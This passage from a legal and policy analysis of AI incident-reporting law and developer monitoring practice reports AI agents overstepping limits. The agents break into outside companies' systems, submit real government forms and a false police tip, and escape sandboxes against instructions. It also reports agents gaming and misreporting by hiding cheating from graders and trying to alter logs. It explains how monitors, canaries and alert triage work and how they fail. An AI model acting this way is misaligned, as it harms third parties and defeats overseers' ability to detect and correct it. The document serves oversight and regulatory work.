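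Doubts about the conditions also compound, because an incident must meet all of them to be reportable. Suppose, for illustration, that a lawyer thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the conduct was deceptive, an 80 per cent chance that the evaluation exception does not apply and a 40 per cent chance that the incident demonstrated enough catastrophic risk. If those judgements are independent, the chance that OpenAI had a duty to report is only about 22 per cent. The incident would probably fall outside the law, even though it had a fair chance of meeting each condition.

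Under EU law, an incident can be reportable even if it involved no deception. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the break-in was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. The Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches fits best, because the agents entered production systems and obtained credentials. OpenAI did notify the AI Office. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026), written for a company that sells AI compliance training, doubts that the Act required the notification. OpenAI's decision to file doesn't settle whether it had to, because a company that is unsure of its duty has a good reason to report anyway. As act legal notes, the Commission has made clear that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing.

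The Act's wording leaves doubt about whether future incidents must be reported. An agent might enter a company's systems, read some files and leave without causing serious harm to property. Developers that have signed the Code might still treat this as a serious cybersecurity breach, but others could dispute that. It is also unclear how the Act applies to unreleased models, because its duties fall on providers, which are companies that place a model on the EU market. OpenAI had built the Hugging Face agents on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one. If an incident involved only an unreleased model, the developer could argue that the duty had not yet begun, although the recital's reference to "development" suggests that it had.

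A dispute over which incidents must be reported may already have started. In September 2026, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a recently discovered security incident known as "RubyGems", according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv presents the missing report as a failure to follow the rules, but adds that the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report.

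### The visa forms, the false tip and the other cases

State law would not require Anthropic to report that a Claude model submitted real visa applications. Nobody was injured, and although the model gave false information to the State Department, the law's deception category covers only deception of the developer. EU law probably does not require a report either, because the forms caused no serious harm.

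The forms probably count under the federal definition. Anthropic had meant the model to use only the practice copy, and unauthorised communication with an outside party is one of the agencies' examples. The main doubt is whether the action was "significant". Twenty false applications that nobody processed did little harm, but a model's decision to replace a broken practice form with a real government one could matter to anyone designing a similar test. The agencies say control incidents range in severity, so this one could qualify and still be among the least severe.

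The false police tip is a closer case. The better reading is that Anthropic directed the model to carry out example tasks, with an implicit limit against false witness statements such as telling the police that it had seen a murder suspect. That would make the tip a control incident, but only because the definition includes implicit limits. On another reading, the model did what Anthropic had asked, because the instructions did not rule out sending forms.

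State law would not have required a report about the tip even if a detective had read it and spent a week investigating it. The tip injured nobody, and making a false police report is not one of the crimes listed in the definition of catastrophic risk. Claude Haiku 4.5, which sent the tip, is also one of Anthropic's smaller models, so it may fall below the computing threshold. California encourages reports about such models but does not require them.

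The earlier break-ins by Anthropic's models show how an incident's classification can change as facts emerge. At first Anthropic blamed only a mistake in the settings, so one could say that the models had followed their instructions in the wrong place. Anthropic later found that the models had also tended to disregard evidence that they were on the real internet, which greatly strengthens the case for a control incident. The mistake in the settings does not rule out that classification, because the agencies expressly include agents that exploit such mistakes.

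The table applies each definition to the published facts. An authority with access to the logs might reach different answers.

| Case | Critical safety incident (states) | Serious incident (EU) | Control incident (US federal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | Probably not | Probably | Yes |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | Probably not | Unclear | Yes |
| Four break-ins (Anthropic) | Probably not | Unclear | Probably |
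| Three companies (Google) | Probably not | Unclear | Probably |
| Visa forms (Anthropic) | No | Probably not | Probably, at low severity |
| False police tip (Anthropic) | No | Probably not | Probably, if implicit limits count |

The unclear EU entries depend on whether each breach was serious and on how far the Act applies when the victim is outside Europe. Anthropic briefed the Commission on its first three break-ins before announcing them, according to CNA's *EU says necessary to monitor high risk AI systems*. A Commission official said at the time that it would see whether it needed to follow up "more formally". The informal briefing does not establish that the incidents met the legal definition.

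### Whether to lower the threshold

The state laws would have required few reports, if any, about the incidents that led governments to demand more reporting. Arnold and Llerena argue that the test for which events must be reported is badly designed. Someone usually has to investigate an event to know whether it was deceptive or showed increased catastrophic risk. A report is meant to start that investigation and supply the information for it. Yet the developer must already have enough of that information to decide that the event qualifies, and must explain on the official form why it does.

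Anthropic's changing explanation supports them. If a duty to report had depended on the models' behaviour, Anthropic could have concluded in good faith in July that it had nothing to report, and the government would have lost the chance to ask questions between July and September.

Arnold and Llerena also doubt that reports of mass harm would tell governments much, because governments would already know about the harm. This argument is less convincing, because a government would certainly notice 50 deaths from a poison but might not know that the poisoner had expert help from a model. The developer's logs could be the only evidence of that help. The existing categories are therefore worth keeping, but reports under them arrive very late.

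New York nearly had a lower threshold. Under its original bill, a "safety incident" included an event that provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm" (Willkie, 2025). *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* listed the kinds of event that could qualify, including a model acting autonomously without a user's request, the theft or escape of its weights, and a critical failure of technical controls. The event did not have to involve deception. The Hugging Face break-in would easily have fitted the list, although OpenAI could still have disputed that it showed an increased risk. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the replacement on 27 March 2026, less than four months before the break-in. It brought key definitions into line with California's (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

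Arnold and Llerena would go further than the original bill. They want the duty to report an event to depend on how much it would teach the government or the public about the risks. Reportable events would include unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in biology or cyberattacks, and failures of safety or security. Theft of a model and loss of control would be reportable even if they caused no harm. They would also focus much more on unreleased models.

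An obvious objection to requiring reports of near misses is that there could be too many, since agents constantly misbehave in small ways. Arnold and Llerena themselves cite a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. If each attempt counted as a near miss, a developer running thousands of tests could send an office more reports than it could handle, and an important one might wait in the queue, as Arden's alert did.

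The number of actual incidents looks manageable. Parnes's count of roughly 30 works out to fewer than two a week across four companies, and even his guess of more than 80 would mean about five a week. The volume of near misses is the main problem, and the proposed solution is to let companies report lesser events periodically or combine them into anonymous totals. A regulator doesn't need a separate file on each of 400 blocked logins, but it would want to know if the number had doubled since the previous quarter.

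Totals alone would show that agents often escape from sandboxes, but not that several companies' sandboxes share the same flaw. To spot a shared flaw, the regulator needs at least a short description of how each type of escape happened.

A harder objection to answer is that the standard is vague. A company cannot easily predict what will change a regulator's understanding of risk, and that phrase is hardly more precise than "materially increased catastrophic risk". Large frontier developers need to know in advance which events they must report, because they face penalties of up to $1 million in California for failing to report. The EU's experience with the word "serious" suggests that a broad definition can leave both the regulator and the company unsure whether a report is due.

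Arnold and Llerena propose letting an agency write detailed rules and revise them as it learns, adding new kinds of event and dropping those it has come to understand. New York gives its office a version of this power. The office may adopt rules and consider additional reporting requirements where they would improve safety and transparency, which may be enough to bring in control incidents or near misses. California's law is more rigid. From January 2027, its Department of Technology must review three definitions each year, but "critical safety incident" is not one of them. The emergency services office can accept federal reporting standards in place of the state's, but SB 53 gives it no general power to widen the categories. The wider reporting that Newsom's expert panel proposed would therefore probably need new legislation.

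The last objection is that reporting takes work, especially in the first days of an incident, when the people who could write a report are also trying to stop the agent. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice at that stage and a fuller account after the event is over or when officials ask for it. They point out that current state reports require little more than a date and a short description, so including more events would add little work. They would reserve the narrow categories for reports that demand much more detail. Even a short report takes some work, since lawyers will want to check it, but much less than investigating an agent's escape, which the developer should be doing anyway.

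Different levels of report need an agreed measure of severity. NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to adopt severity scores but list the subject among their areas for future work. Until a common scale exists, legislators could rely on facts that are easier to establish than severity. For example, they could require a developer to report whenever its agent enters an outside organisation's system without permission. That rule would cover the incidents involving Hugging Face and the Medicare portal and the break-ins by Anthropic's and Google's models, and nobody would have to decide what the agent intended or how close it had come to a catastrophe. It would miss the visa forms and the false tip, which involved websites open to anyone, so those would have to go into a periodic report.

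## How internal monitoring finds an incident

A developer can apply these definitions only to events its staff have noticed. Agents do far more than staff can watch, so software handles the first stages of monitoring. One program records what each agent does, and another, often a second AI model, scores the record for signs of trouble. A high enough score produces an alert. Someone triages the alert and either discards it or passes it to investigators, who work out what happened.

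Any stage can fail while the others work. Nobody read Arden's alert for three days. OpenAI's responders investigated an alert in June but let the evaluation continue. Anthropic had transcripts of its models' break-ins but didn't search them until July. A better scoring model might have helped Anthropic, but it would have done little for Arden or OpenAI, which already had their alerts.

### What each kind of record shows

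Many models write out their reasoning as they work. Fortune describes this text, called the *chain of thought*, as a kind of "thinking aloud" about what the model is trying to do. It is one of several sources of evidence, and all of them have gaps.

| Source | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | What the agent is trying to do and what it believes about its situation | Anything the agent has wrong or doesn't write down |
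| Sequence of actions | Commands, tool use and messages, in order | The purpose of the actions and their effects elsewhere |
| Scaffolding | The agent's tools and permissions, and the requests that the software refused | Activity that goes around the scaffolding |
| Host machine | New programs, changed files, gains in access rights | Purpose, and activity on other machines |
| Network traffic | Which systems the agent contacted, when and how much data moved | Purpose, and often the content |
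| Outsiders' reports | Effects on real systems | Often the cause, and whatever outsiders fail to notice |

A model's written reasoning is the most direct evidence of its purpose. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI found that its models had sometimes tried to hide their cheating from the software that graded them, and that their reasoning was "highly explicit" about this. That strengthens the case that the incident involved deception under the state laws, although OpenAI found little sign of attempts to mislead human reviewers.

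But an agent's reasoning also contains its mistakes. A model that believed Anthropic's assurance that it was in a simulation could attack a real company while reasoning as if it were trying to do well on a test, and a monitor that looked only for bad intentions might miss the attack. A network log would show where the traffic was going. On a personal web page comparing OpenAI's and Anthropic's methods, yuqianfu calls written reasoning a strong but fragile signal and says OpenAI has emphasised it, whereas Anthropic's published tools mostly organise, group and summarise large numbers of long transcripts for people to review.

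An agent's actions are easier to understand in sequence than one at a time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models gave up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one test on a public benchmark, OpenAI told it to post its results only to Slack. The benchmark's instructions asked for results on GitHub, so the model spent an hour finding a gap in its sandbox and posted them there. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it.

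In another case, the same model got past a security check through a series of steps that each looked acceptable. It told the user what it was doing. A monitor that judges each command separately can miss this, so OpenAI built one that reads the whole *trajectory* (everything the agent has done so far) and looks for signs that the agent is bypassing a limit.

Ordinary security tools were not designed to detect AI incidents. Participants in NIST's May workshop warned that monitoring networks, devices and accounts may miss unauthorised agent actions and changes in a model's behaviour, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Microsoft lists other signals that these tools don't record, including odd patterns in a model's output and a sudden rise in user reports.

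Ordinary tools produced OpenAI's alerts. On 27 June, a security tool flagged a port sweep, in which a program tries many network entry points to see which are open. The 5 July alert came after agents overloaded an internal server until it stopped working. On 19 July, unusual activity involving accounts and access rights triggered an alert. As far as OpenAI's report shows, none of these alerts came from a monitor that read the agents' reasoning, even though the agents had been leaving one another written notes since May.

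Network records are also hard to falsify, because an agent that controls one machine can't change what other equipment has already recorded about its traffic. TechRadar's *Rethinking data center defense for AI threats* makes this argument, and its author works for a company that sells network monitoring. He concedes that older tools can't capture all the traffic in newer AI data centres.

Outsiders have evidence that a developer can't collect. The developer knows what commands its agent sent, but Parnes points out that only the receiving organisation can see what those commands did. OpenAI says that Hugging Face was already reconstructing the agents' movements with open-source AI models when the two companies' teams made contact.

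Federal practice 3, on monitoring for unexpected activity, combines most of these sources and names the model, scaffolding, host and network as layers to watch. National Law Review adds that developers should first define each agent's security boundary and permitted actions. Without that definition, a monitor can't tell whether activity is permitted, since a connection to GitHub can be routine for one agent and an escape for another.

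The agencies also suggest placing *canaries* in the test environment. A canary is a decoy, such as a fake password, that an agent has no reason to use while it stays within its task, so any use is a strong sign of an escape. OpenAI says it is adding similar tripwires.

Parnes objects that practice 3 leaves out identity, meaning the accounts, keys and permissions through which an agent acts. OpenAI's experience supports him, because the alert that finally exposed the Hugging Face incident came from identity records. OpenAI has since included these records in the basic monitoring it is introducing across its research systems.

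### Stopping actions, reviewing them and searching old logs

Some monitors check an action before the agent takes it and can block it. Blocking an action can turn an incident into a near miss, but the developer learns from it only if someone reads the record. For example, in the "auto-review" mode of OpenAI's coding product, a second model examines any action that needs extra permission, then blocks it or asks the user.

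The drawback is that monitoring can interrupt work. OpenAI's trajectory monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI deliberately made the first version cautious and has been adjusting the monitor to reduce unnecessary pauses.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. In one of those, the model tried and failed to get into other employees' machines. In another, it issued a command that would have shut down every program it had permission to stop, but the command timed out. Both look like near misses, and their low severity rating seems to depend partly on the luck that they failed.

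Most monitoring reviews an agent's actions after they happen, so the detection delay depends on how soon a person looks. Participants in the NIST workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond, according to MeriTalk. At Hugging Face, the agents went from running code on one machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours, so a team that read its alerts once a day could have seen none of them until the agents already had that access.

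OpenAI has set itself much shorter targets. Its reasoning monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Searching old logs finds incidents later than other methods do, but the people searching know what to look for. After July, OpenAI reviewed millions of past training and test runs. It found that cheating had become more common during the training that led to the model behind most of the break-in, and that the same model had increasingly probed its surroundings. No single alert would have revealed these trends. OpenAI also found that an agent had first written a file to the internal server on 20 April, almost three months before the break-in.

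Such searches depend on what the developer kept. CISA warned in August that logs can be useless if they arrive late, lack detail, have unreliable timestamps or are kept only as summaries. Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (2026) gives the federal baseline as six months in searchable form and a year in slower storage. Anthropic found a January break-in in August, when the record would no longer have been in searchable storage under that rule.

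In slides, Amazon Web Services (2026) advises companies to keep logs for at least their average time to detect an incident. That is probably too short for AI incidents, because some take longer than average to detect, and the average leaves out incidents that nobody has found yet.

MeriTalk reports that preserving records of prompts, outputs and tool use can conflict with protecting the sensitive information in them. Once Arden's agent had read the freight company's customer records, Arden's own logs probably contained them too. Deleting those records would protect the customers but destroy evidence that Arden could not recreate, because the model may behave differently if given the same task again.

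### An invented alert queue

The figures in this example are invented. A developer's agents carry out one million runs a day, and its monitors flag 0.1 per cent of them, producing 1,000 alerts. Each review takes 15 minutes. The team has 100 reviewer-hours a day, enough for 400 reviews, so the backlog grows by 600 alerts a day.

If reviewers take the oldest alerts first, the delay keeps growing. After 30 days, 18,000 alerts are waiting, and a new alert will wait 45 days for review, no matter how quickly the monitor raised it. If reviewers took the newest first, they would review 400 alerts a day with little delay but would never reach the other 600 that arrive each day.

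Ranking alerts by severity changes which ones wait for review. Suppose software rates 50 of each day's alerts high, 250 medium and 700 low. Reviewers who can read 400 alerts a day can read all the high and medium ones on the day they arrive, plus 100 of the low ones.

| Order of review | Wait for a high or medium alert raised on day 30 | Wait for a low alert raised on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Oldest first | 45 days | 45 days |
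| By severity, then oldest first | Same day | 180 days |

The backlog still grows by 600 a day, but it now contains only low-rated alerts. This is a large improvement if the ratings are right. But a real incident that the software wrongly rates as low waits four times as long as it would have without ranking. The false police tip could easily have received a low rating, since filling in a web form looks harmless. Reviewers can limit the risk by reading a random sample of the low-rated alerts to estimate how often the ratings are wrong.

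The developer could clear the queue with 250 reviewer-hours a day, or with a monitor that flagged only 0.04 per cent of runs. But a stricter monitor would miss some real incidents, and false alarms are hard to avoid when incidents are rare. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* cites one laboratory's count of six incidents in 141,006 evaluations, the same number of evaluations as in Anthropic's first search. If a monitor had flagged 0.1 per cent of those evaluations and caught all six incidents, 135 of its 141 alerts would still have been false.

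OpenAI's investigation found that agents were more likely to join the improvised message board on the internal server the longer they worked and the harder their task was. The 22 per cent of test tasks that no model had ever solved made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. This suggests that a developer could rank runs better by reviewing long runs on unsolved tasks first, even if nothing in them looks severe.

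An AI model could also do the first review, which would add capacity cheaply. CISA's guidance treats the output of such a model as derived data, not an authoritative record of events. If the model classifies an alert as harmless, the developer still needs to keep the underlying log in case the classification is wrong.

### Why test runs had less monitoring than products

Developers monitored their products more closely than their tests, partly on purpose. OpenAI ran its cyber evaluation without the filters that stop customers from using its models for hacking, because the evaluation was meant to measure the models' full capabilities. After the incident, OpenAI tried auto-review on some of the runs involved and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. The models' tendency to attack systems outside the task fell to less than 1 per cent of its previous level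 when they ran with the instructions and software from OpenAI's commercial coding product. OpenAI calls both results preliminary, and nobody outside the company has confirmed them.

Developers can stop a filter from blocking during a test but still let it alert staff, which leaves the model's score unchanged. In a hacking test, however, the filter would alert them constantly, because hacking is the assignment. That probably made the alert of 27 June easier to explain away, since a port sweep is normal for an agent told to attack something. A monitor for such tests needs to establish whether the target is a practice copy or a real system.

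OpenAI also says that its reasoning monitors focused more on its internal coding agents than on research work such as training and testing. On 20 July, the day it linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face, it published a post on long-horizon models. The post reported no serious circumvention of the new safeguards in the several weeks since OpenAI had restored access to one such model. That statement was about the model's limited internal use, while the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in evaluations.

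OpenAI now intends to monitor models' reasoning whenever they have access to tools. By late August it had extended the monitors to training and evaluations of its frontier models, but coverage was still incomplete. The monitors use computing power that could otherwise go to research or products, and OpenAI says it is investing "significantly more compute resources" in them.

According to OpenAI, the new system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The actual detection delay was nine days. OpenAI's claim may overstate how well the system would detect future incidents, because the company improved it after learning what the agents had done, and a monitor usually does better on an incident its designers have already studied than on the next one.

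Paging staff earlier would also have helped only if they had acted on the alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company "missed and failed to act on" several signs. The new rule on pausing may therefore matter more than the new monitors. The port sweep on 27 June was real, so staff could not have dismissed the alert as false. The rule would have required a pause if it covered that type of alert.

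### Protecting and testing the monitors

Monitors are only useful if agents can't interfere with them. In the Hugging Face runs, models sometimes tried to erase or alter their message logs. OpenAI found that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors used.

Under federal practice 4, on validating and securing monitors, developers should keep agents away from the monitoring software and its logs. They should also assume that an agent's output may contain material aimed at the monitor. A monitor that is itself an AI model is exposed to prompt injection because it has to read that output. The agencies recommend *red-teaming* the monitors, which means having people and AI systems try to defeat them before a real agent does.

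A monitor can also fail without interference, and the lack of alerts then looks just like good behaviour. The Vanguard USA reports that the federal guidance calls for policies on shutting agents down when a monitor fails or is tampered with.

Regular testing would reveal such a failure, and OpenAI is adding automated checks that its controls still work. These checks should cover the people who read the alerts as well as the software. If Arden had planted a harmless test event a week before the break-in and timed the response, it might have discovered that its alerts were going unread for three days.

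## When a developer is taken to know of an incident

Deadlines in AI laws mostly start when the developer learns of an incident, and no AI law clearly starts one when a monitor raises an alert. But the laws use different words for learning, and they don't specify whose knowledge, or which software's output, counts as the company's knowledge. Arden's monitor flagged the break-in at the freight company on Monday at 14:20, but nobody at Arden knew there was anything to report until an engineer understood it on Thursday at 15:00. A 72-hour deadline that ran from the alert would have expired 40 minutes earlier, at 14:20 on Thursday.

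Arden's break-in probably wasn't reportable under the state laws, but suppose for comparison that it was.

### How each law words its trigger

A *trigger* is the fact or state of knowledge that starts a reporting deadline.

| Law | Operative words | What the developer must know |
|---|---|---|
| California | "discovering" | That the incident happened |
| New York | "a determination", or "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" | Its own conclusion that an incident happened, or facts that would support one |
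| Illinois | "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" | Facts that would support the conclusion |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | "without undue delay" | Not stated |
| EU Code of Practice | "become aware of the involvement of their model" | That its own model was involved |

California's deadline runs from "discovering" the critical safety incident, in the text of the law that Counsel Stack reproduces. The law doesn't define the word. In the ordinary sense of "discovering", an unread alert would not be enough. However, US courts have sometimes read the word more broadly. For example, when they decide how long a victim of fraud has to sue, discovery can include what a reasonably careful person would have found.

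*Section 1422 Reporting* (New York State Senate, 2026) gives two triggers for New York's deadline. One is a determination, which requires someone to weigh the facts and conclude that an incident occurred. The other applies once the developer learns facts that would support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, even if the developer doesn't draw that conclusion. If Arden's engineer had seen real customer records in the logs and not considered them a problem, Arden would not have made a determination, but its deadline would probably have started.

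The two triggers can fall on different days, and the law joins them only with "or". The better reading is that the earlier date counts, because otherwise a developer could always wait for its own determination, and the reasonable-belief trigger would be pointless. A developer arguing for the later date could cite the governor's statement of December 2025, which mentions only the determination (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). But the enacted text contains both triggers and carries more weight. National Law Review advises companies to assess the trigger while they investigate, and not to assume they can always wait for final confirmation.

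Illinois avoids this problem. The Illinois General Assembly adopted the reasonable-belief trigger alone.

All three states set a separate, shorter deadline for an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and it starts when the developer "discovers" that risk. Courts often presume that different words in one law have different meanings, so in New York and Illinois a developer with a reasonable belief but no certainty might have to file the ordinary report but not yet the urgent warning. The question is untested, but a court could avoid this odd result by holding that a developer discovers a risk as soon as it learns facts that make the harm likely.

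In the EU, Article 55 requires providers to report "without undue delay" but doesn't specify when the delay starts. The same sentence, as quoted by act legal, also requires them to "keep track of" serious incidents, so a regulator could argue that taking months to notice an incident is itself an undue delay.

The Code is clearer about when the deadline starts for its signatories. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, it starts when a signatory becomes aware that its own model was involved. For the Hugging Face break-in, that was most plausibly 20 July, when OpenAI connected the attack with its own agents.

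Signatories need only "suspect with reasonable likelihood" that their model caused the harm. If a patient dies after a doctor follows a model's advice on a dose, the developer may know what the model advised weeks before anyone establishes the cause of death, and it can't wait for the autopsy. The wording is less clear when the developer only suspects that the model was its own, because it is debatable whether suspicion makes it "aware" of that.

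### From a log entry to a conclusion

Arden learned of the incident in stages before reporting it. Suppose the engineer opened the alert at 13:00 on Thursday and suspected a break-in. By 15:00 she was sure of it, and she told the head of incident response, who concluded at 18:00 that Arden had to report.

| State | At Arden | California | New York and Illinois | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The facts sit in a log | Monday, 14:00 | No | No | No |
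| A monitor has flagged them | Monday, 14:20 | Probably not | Probably not, but unsettled | Probably not |
| An employee suspects | Thursday, 13:00 | Probably not | If the facts already support a reasonable belief | If the model's involvement is clear and only its effect is in doubt |
| A responsible person has concluded | Thursday, 18:00 | Yes | Yes, at the latest | Yes, at the latest |

The most likely starting point is 15:00, when the engineer was sure. It could be somewhat earlier under the New York and Illinois laws, and Arden could argue for 18:00 in California. These times span five hours, but the alert came almost three days before the engineer first suspected an incident, so whether an alert counts matters far more for Arden than which employee's knowledge does.

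In the Medicare case, the dispute would be about what people knew, since OpenAI had recorded the breach at least 29 days before it gave notice. If the breach had been reportable under a law with a reasonable-belief trigger, OpenAI probably could not have postponed the deadline because it wanted to finish investigating.

### When a company is "aware" of a data breach

European regulators have already interpreted similar wording in the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law. It requires companies to report a breach of personal data within 72 hours of becoming "aware" of it, where feasible. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, explains in its guidelines that a company is aware when it has "a reasonable degree of certainty" that a security incident has compromised personal data.

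Under the guidelines, a company that receives a tip or detects a possible intrusion may carry out a short investigation to check whether a breach happened, and it doesn't count as aware while it checks. But it must start as soon as possible, and the initial investigation should continue long after the first alert only in exceptional cases. A company that fails to act in time may have broken the duty to notify, even if it never became certain that a breach had happened.

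This is probably the best guide to the EU's AI rules, which use the same two phrases, "aware" and "without undue delay". Under it, Arden could take a few hours on Thursday to establish that the booking system was real, but could not ignore the alert for three days.

The comparison has limits. The GDPR requires companies to have security measures appropriate to the risk, and the guidelines treat the ability to detect breaches promptly as an essential part of those measures. The nearest equivalent in the AI rules is the voluntary Code, which asks signatories to document relevant information before an incident occurs because it could otherwise be lost. A data breach is also usually easier to recognise than an AI incident. An employee who loses an unencrypted USB stick knows at once that the data are gone, while a developer may need days to work out whether its agent deceived anyone.

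American courts do not have to follow European guidance. A "reasonable belief" also sounds like a lower standard than "a reasonable degree of certainty", so New York's deadline could start earlier than the GDPR's on the same facts.

### When a company decides that an incident is material

The SEC (2023), the US securities regulator, requires public companies to disclose *material* cybersecurity incidents, roughly those that a reasonable investor would consider important. A company has four business days to disclose an incident after it determines that the incident is material, so it can know about the incident for some time before the four days begin. To stop companies from delaying that determination, the rule requires them to make it "without unreasonable delay after discovery", as Gibson Dunn's *SEC Adopts New Rules on Cybersecurity Disclosure for Public Companies* explains.

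The SEC originally proposed "as soon as reasonably practicable" but softened the wording after companies objected, according to a summary on JD Supra. It refused to guarantee that companies would escape liability if they tried to decide promptly. But it said that following "normal internal practices" and disclosure procedures would be enough to show good faith, according to another JD Supra summary.

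New York's determination trigger resembles this rule. Judging whether an incident shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" takes expertise and leaves room for disagreement, much like judging what matters to investors. However, New York has no requirement for how quickly a developer must make the determination, so the reasonable-belief trigger has to limit delay.

There is also less reason to let an AI developer wait than a company making a securities filing. A securities filing is public, and investors may buy or sell because of a mistaken one. Reports under the three state AI laws are exempt from public-records requests, and the developer may amend them when it learns more. A premature report to New York wastes some officials' time but does little other harm, so the securities rule only weakly supports letting a developer wait until a committee has decided.

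### Which employees count

A company has *actual knowledge* of an incident when the people who act for it in fact know of it. General US agency law usually *attributes* an employee's knowledge to the company if that knowledge is material to the employee's duties. The main exception is an employee acting against the company, such as one who has stolen a model's weights and is hiding the theft.

At Arden, an engineer whose job includes reviewing alerts would almost certainly count, but a salesperson who overheard the engineer at lunch probably wouldn't. On this approach, Arden knew at 15:00, and the three hours the news took to reach the head of incident response gave it no extra time to report.

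A 1995 case from New Zealand, *Meridian Global Funds Management Asia v Securities Commission*, supports that result. An investment manager had bought a large shareholding for his company without the board's knowledge, and the law required prompt disclosure of such holdings. The Privy Council in London attributed the manager's knowledge to the company. It reasoned that a board could otherwise postpone disclosure by supervising its managers as little as possible. The decision doesn't bind American courts, but the reasoning applies equally well to a company whose executives prefer not to hear from the monitoring team.

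The adopted European guidelines on personal data breaches don't directly identify whose awareness starts the 72-hour deadline for notification. Rasle (2022), in *Public consultation on Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR*, complained about the same omission in the draft. He reported that employees at some companies deliberately delayed telling senior managers, in the mistaken belief that this stopped the 72 hours from starting. He thought the draft implied that any employee's awareness was enough, because it included an instruction to pass news of a breach upwards. The adopted guidelines contain the same instruction.

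Securities lawyers approach the problem through internal procedures. One JD Supra article advises public companies to ensure that anyone who learns of an incident immediately tells the people who decide on disclosure. That is sensible for AI developers too, but a rule about who should be told doesn't determine when the company knew of the incident.

Knowledge can also be spread over several people. One Arden engineer might know that the agent reached the internet, another that the password still works, and a third that the freight company's records have appeared in a log. None of them alone has enough information to believe that a break-in occurred, but together they do. It is unsettled whether Arden has then learned the facts. The New York and Illinois wording favours combining what the engineers know, because it refers to facts that the developer learns. California's wording favours waiting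 until somebody makes the connection, since it's hard to say that a company has discovered something that none of its staff has realised.

### Hard cases

#### An alert unread for two weeks

Suppose a monitor flags an incident on 1 March and someone first reads the alert on 15 March. All three state deadlines most likely start on 15 March, because nobody had discovered or learned of the incident before then. Under the European data-protection guidelines, the delay itself could breach the duty to notify, even if the company only became aware of the incident on 15 March.

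The same delay may breach a separate duty under the state laws. Large frontier developers must follow the risk-management plans they publish, which must cover how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. Illinois applies this duty from 2028. New York's Attorney General can seek penalties from a developer that departs from its plan, as National Law Review notes. If the developer had promised in its plan that staff would review alerts within a day, it would have broken the plan by 2 March, even if it reported the incident on time. But a developer that promised only "appropriate" review would be much harder to penalise.

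#### A monitor that is an AI model

Now suppose the monitor is an AI model and its label is correct. On 1 March it labels an agent's activity as a break-in to a real company's systems and probably a reportable incident. The label contains the conclusion as well as the facts, and the developer installed the monitor to draw such conclusions. If a human reviewer had written the same note, a court would probably hold that the developer knew of the incident.

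The law attributes to a developer what its people know, though, and software isn't legally an employee or an agent. A more practical objection is that most of the labels may be wrong. In the earlier calculation, only six of the 141 alerts were real incidents, so about 4 per cent of the labels were right. That is too low a chance to establish a reasonable belief. If every label counted as knowledge, the developer would face 141 deadlines for six incidents.

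Whether a monitor's label means the developer knows of an incident should therefore depend on the monitor's record and on how the developer uses it. If 95 of its last 100 labels of this kind were right, it is hard to argue that the next one gives the developer no reason to believe an incident has occurred. The same is true if the developer lets the monitor shut agents down without human approval, because the developer is then already acting on the monitor's conclusions. At present, a court would probably look for a human who had read the label. The wording in New York and Illinois leaves more room than California's to argue that no human needs to have read it.

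In the Anthropic case, the agent stopped after concluding that its target was not part of the exercise. If a human contractor working for Anthropic had realised this, the company might well have been taken to know it from that moment. Existing law would probably treat the agent's conclusion as a log entry rather than as the company's knowledge.

#### An outside evaluator who knows first

Suppose Arden hires a firm to test its model. The firm sees the model enter a real system on 1 March and tells Arden on 10 March. The reporting period probably starts on 10 March, when someone at Arden learns of the incident.

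The data-protection guidelines cover a similar relationship. A company that has another firm process its data generally becomes aware of a breach when that firm informs it. Rasle objected that this gives the company no time to check whether the firm is right. The same objection applies to AI, since Arden may need to check its own logs before it has a reasonable belief. Under the securities rule, companies don't have to question service providers outside their regular channels of communication, according to Jenner & Block's *SEC Adopts Rules on Cybersecurity Risk Management, Strategy, Governance and Incident Disclosure*.

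EU legislators did count an outsider's knowledge elsewhere in the AI Act. For high-risk systems, the European Union's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024) sets an outer limit for reporting that can run from when the provider or, where applicable, the *deployer* (the organisation using the system) becomes aware. Article 55 has no such wording, which suggests that an evaluator's knowledge doesn't automatically count for general-purpose models. It might still count as Arden's knowledge if the evaluator was acting as Arden's agent in the legal sense, for instance because Arden had given it the job of receiving and assessing incident reports.

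#### A victim's email to a support address

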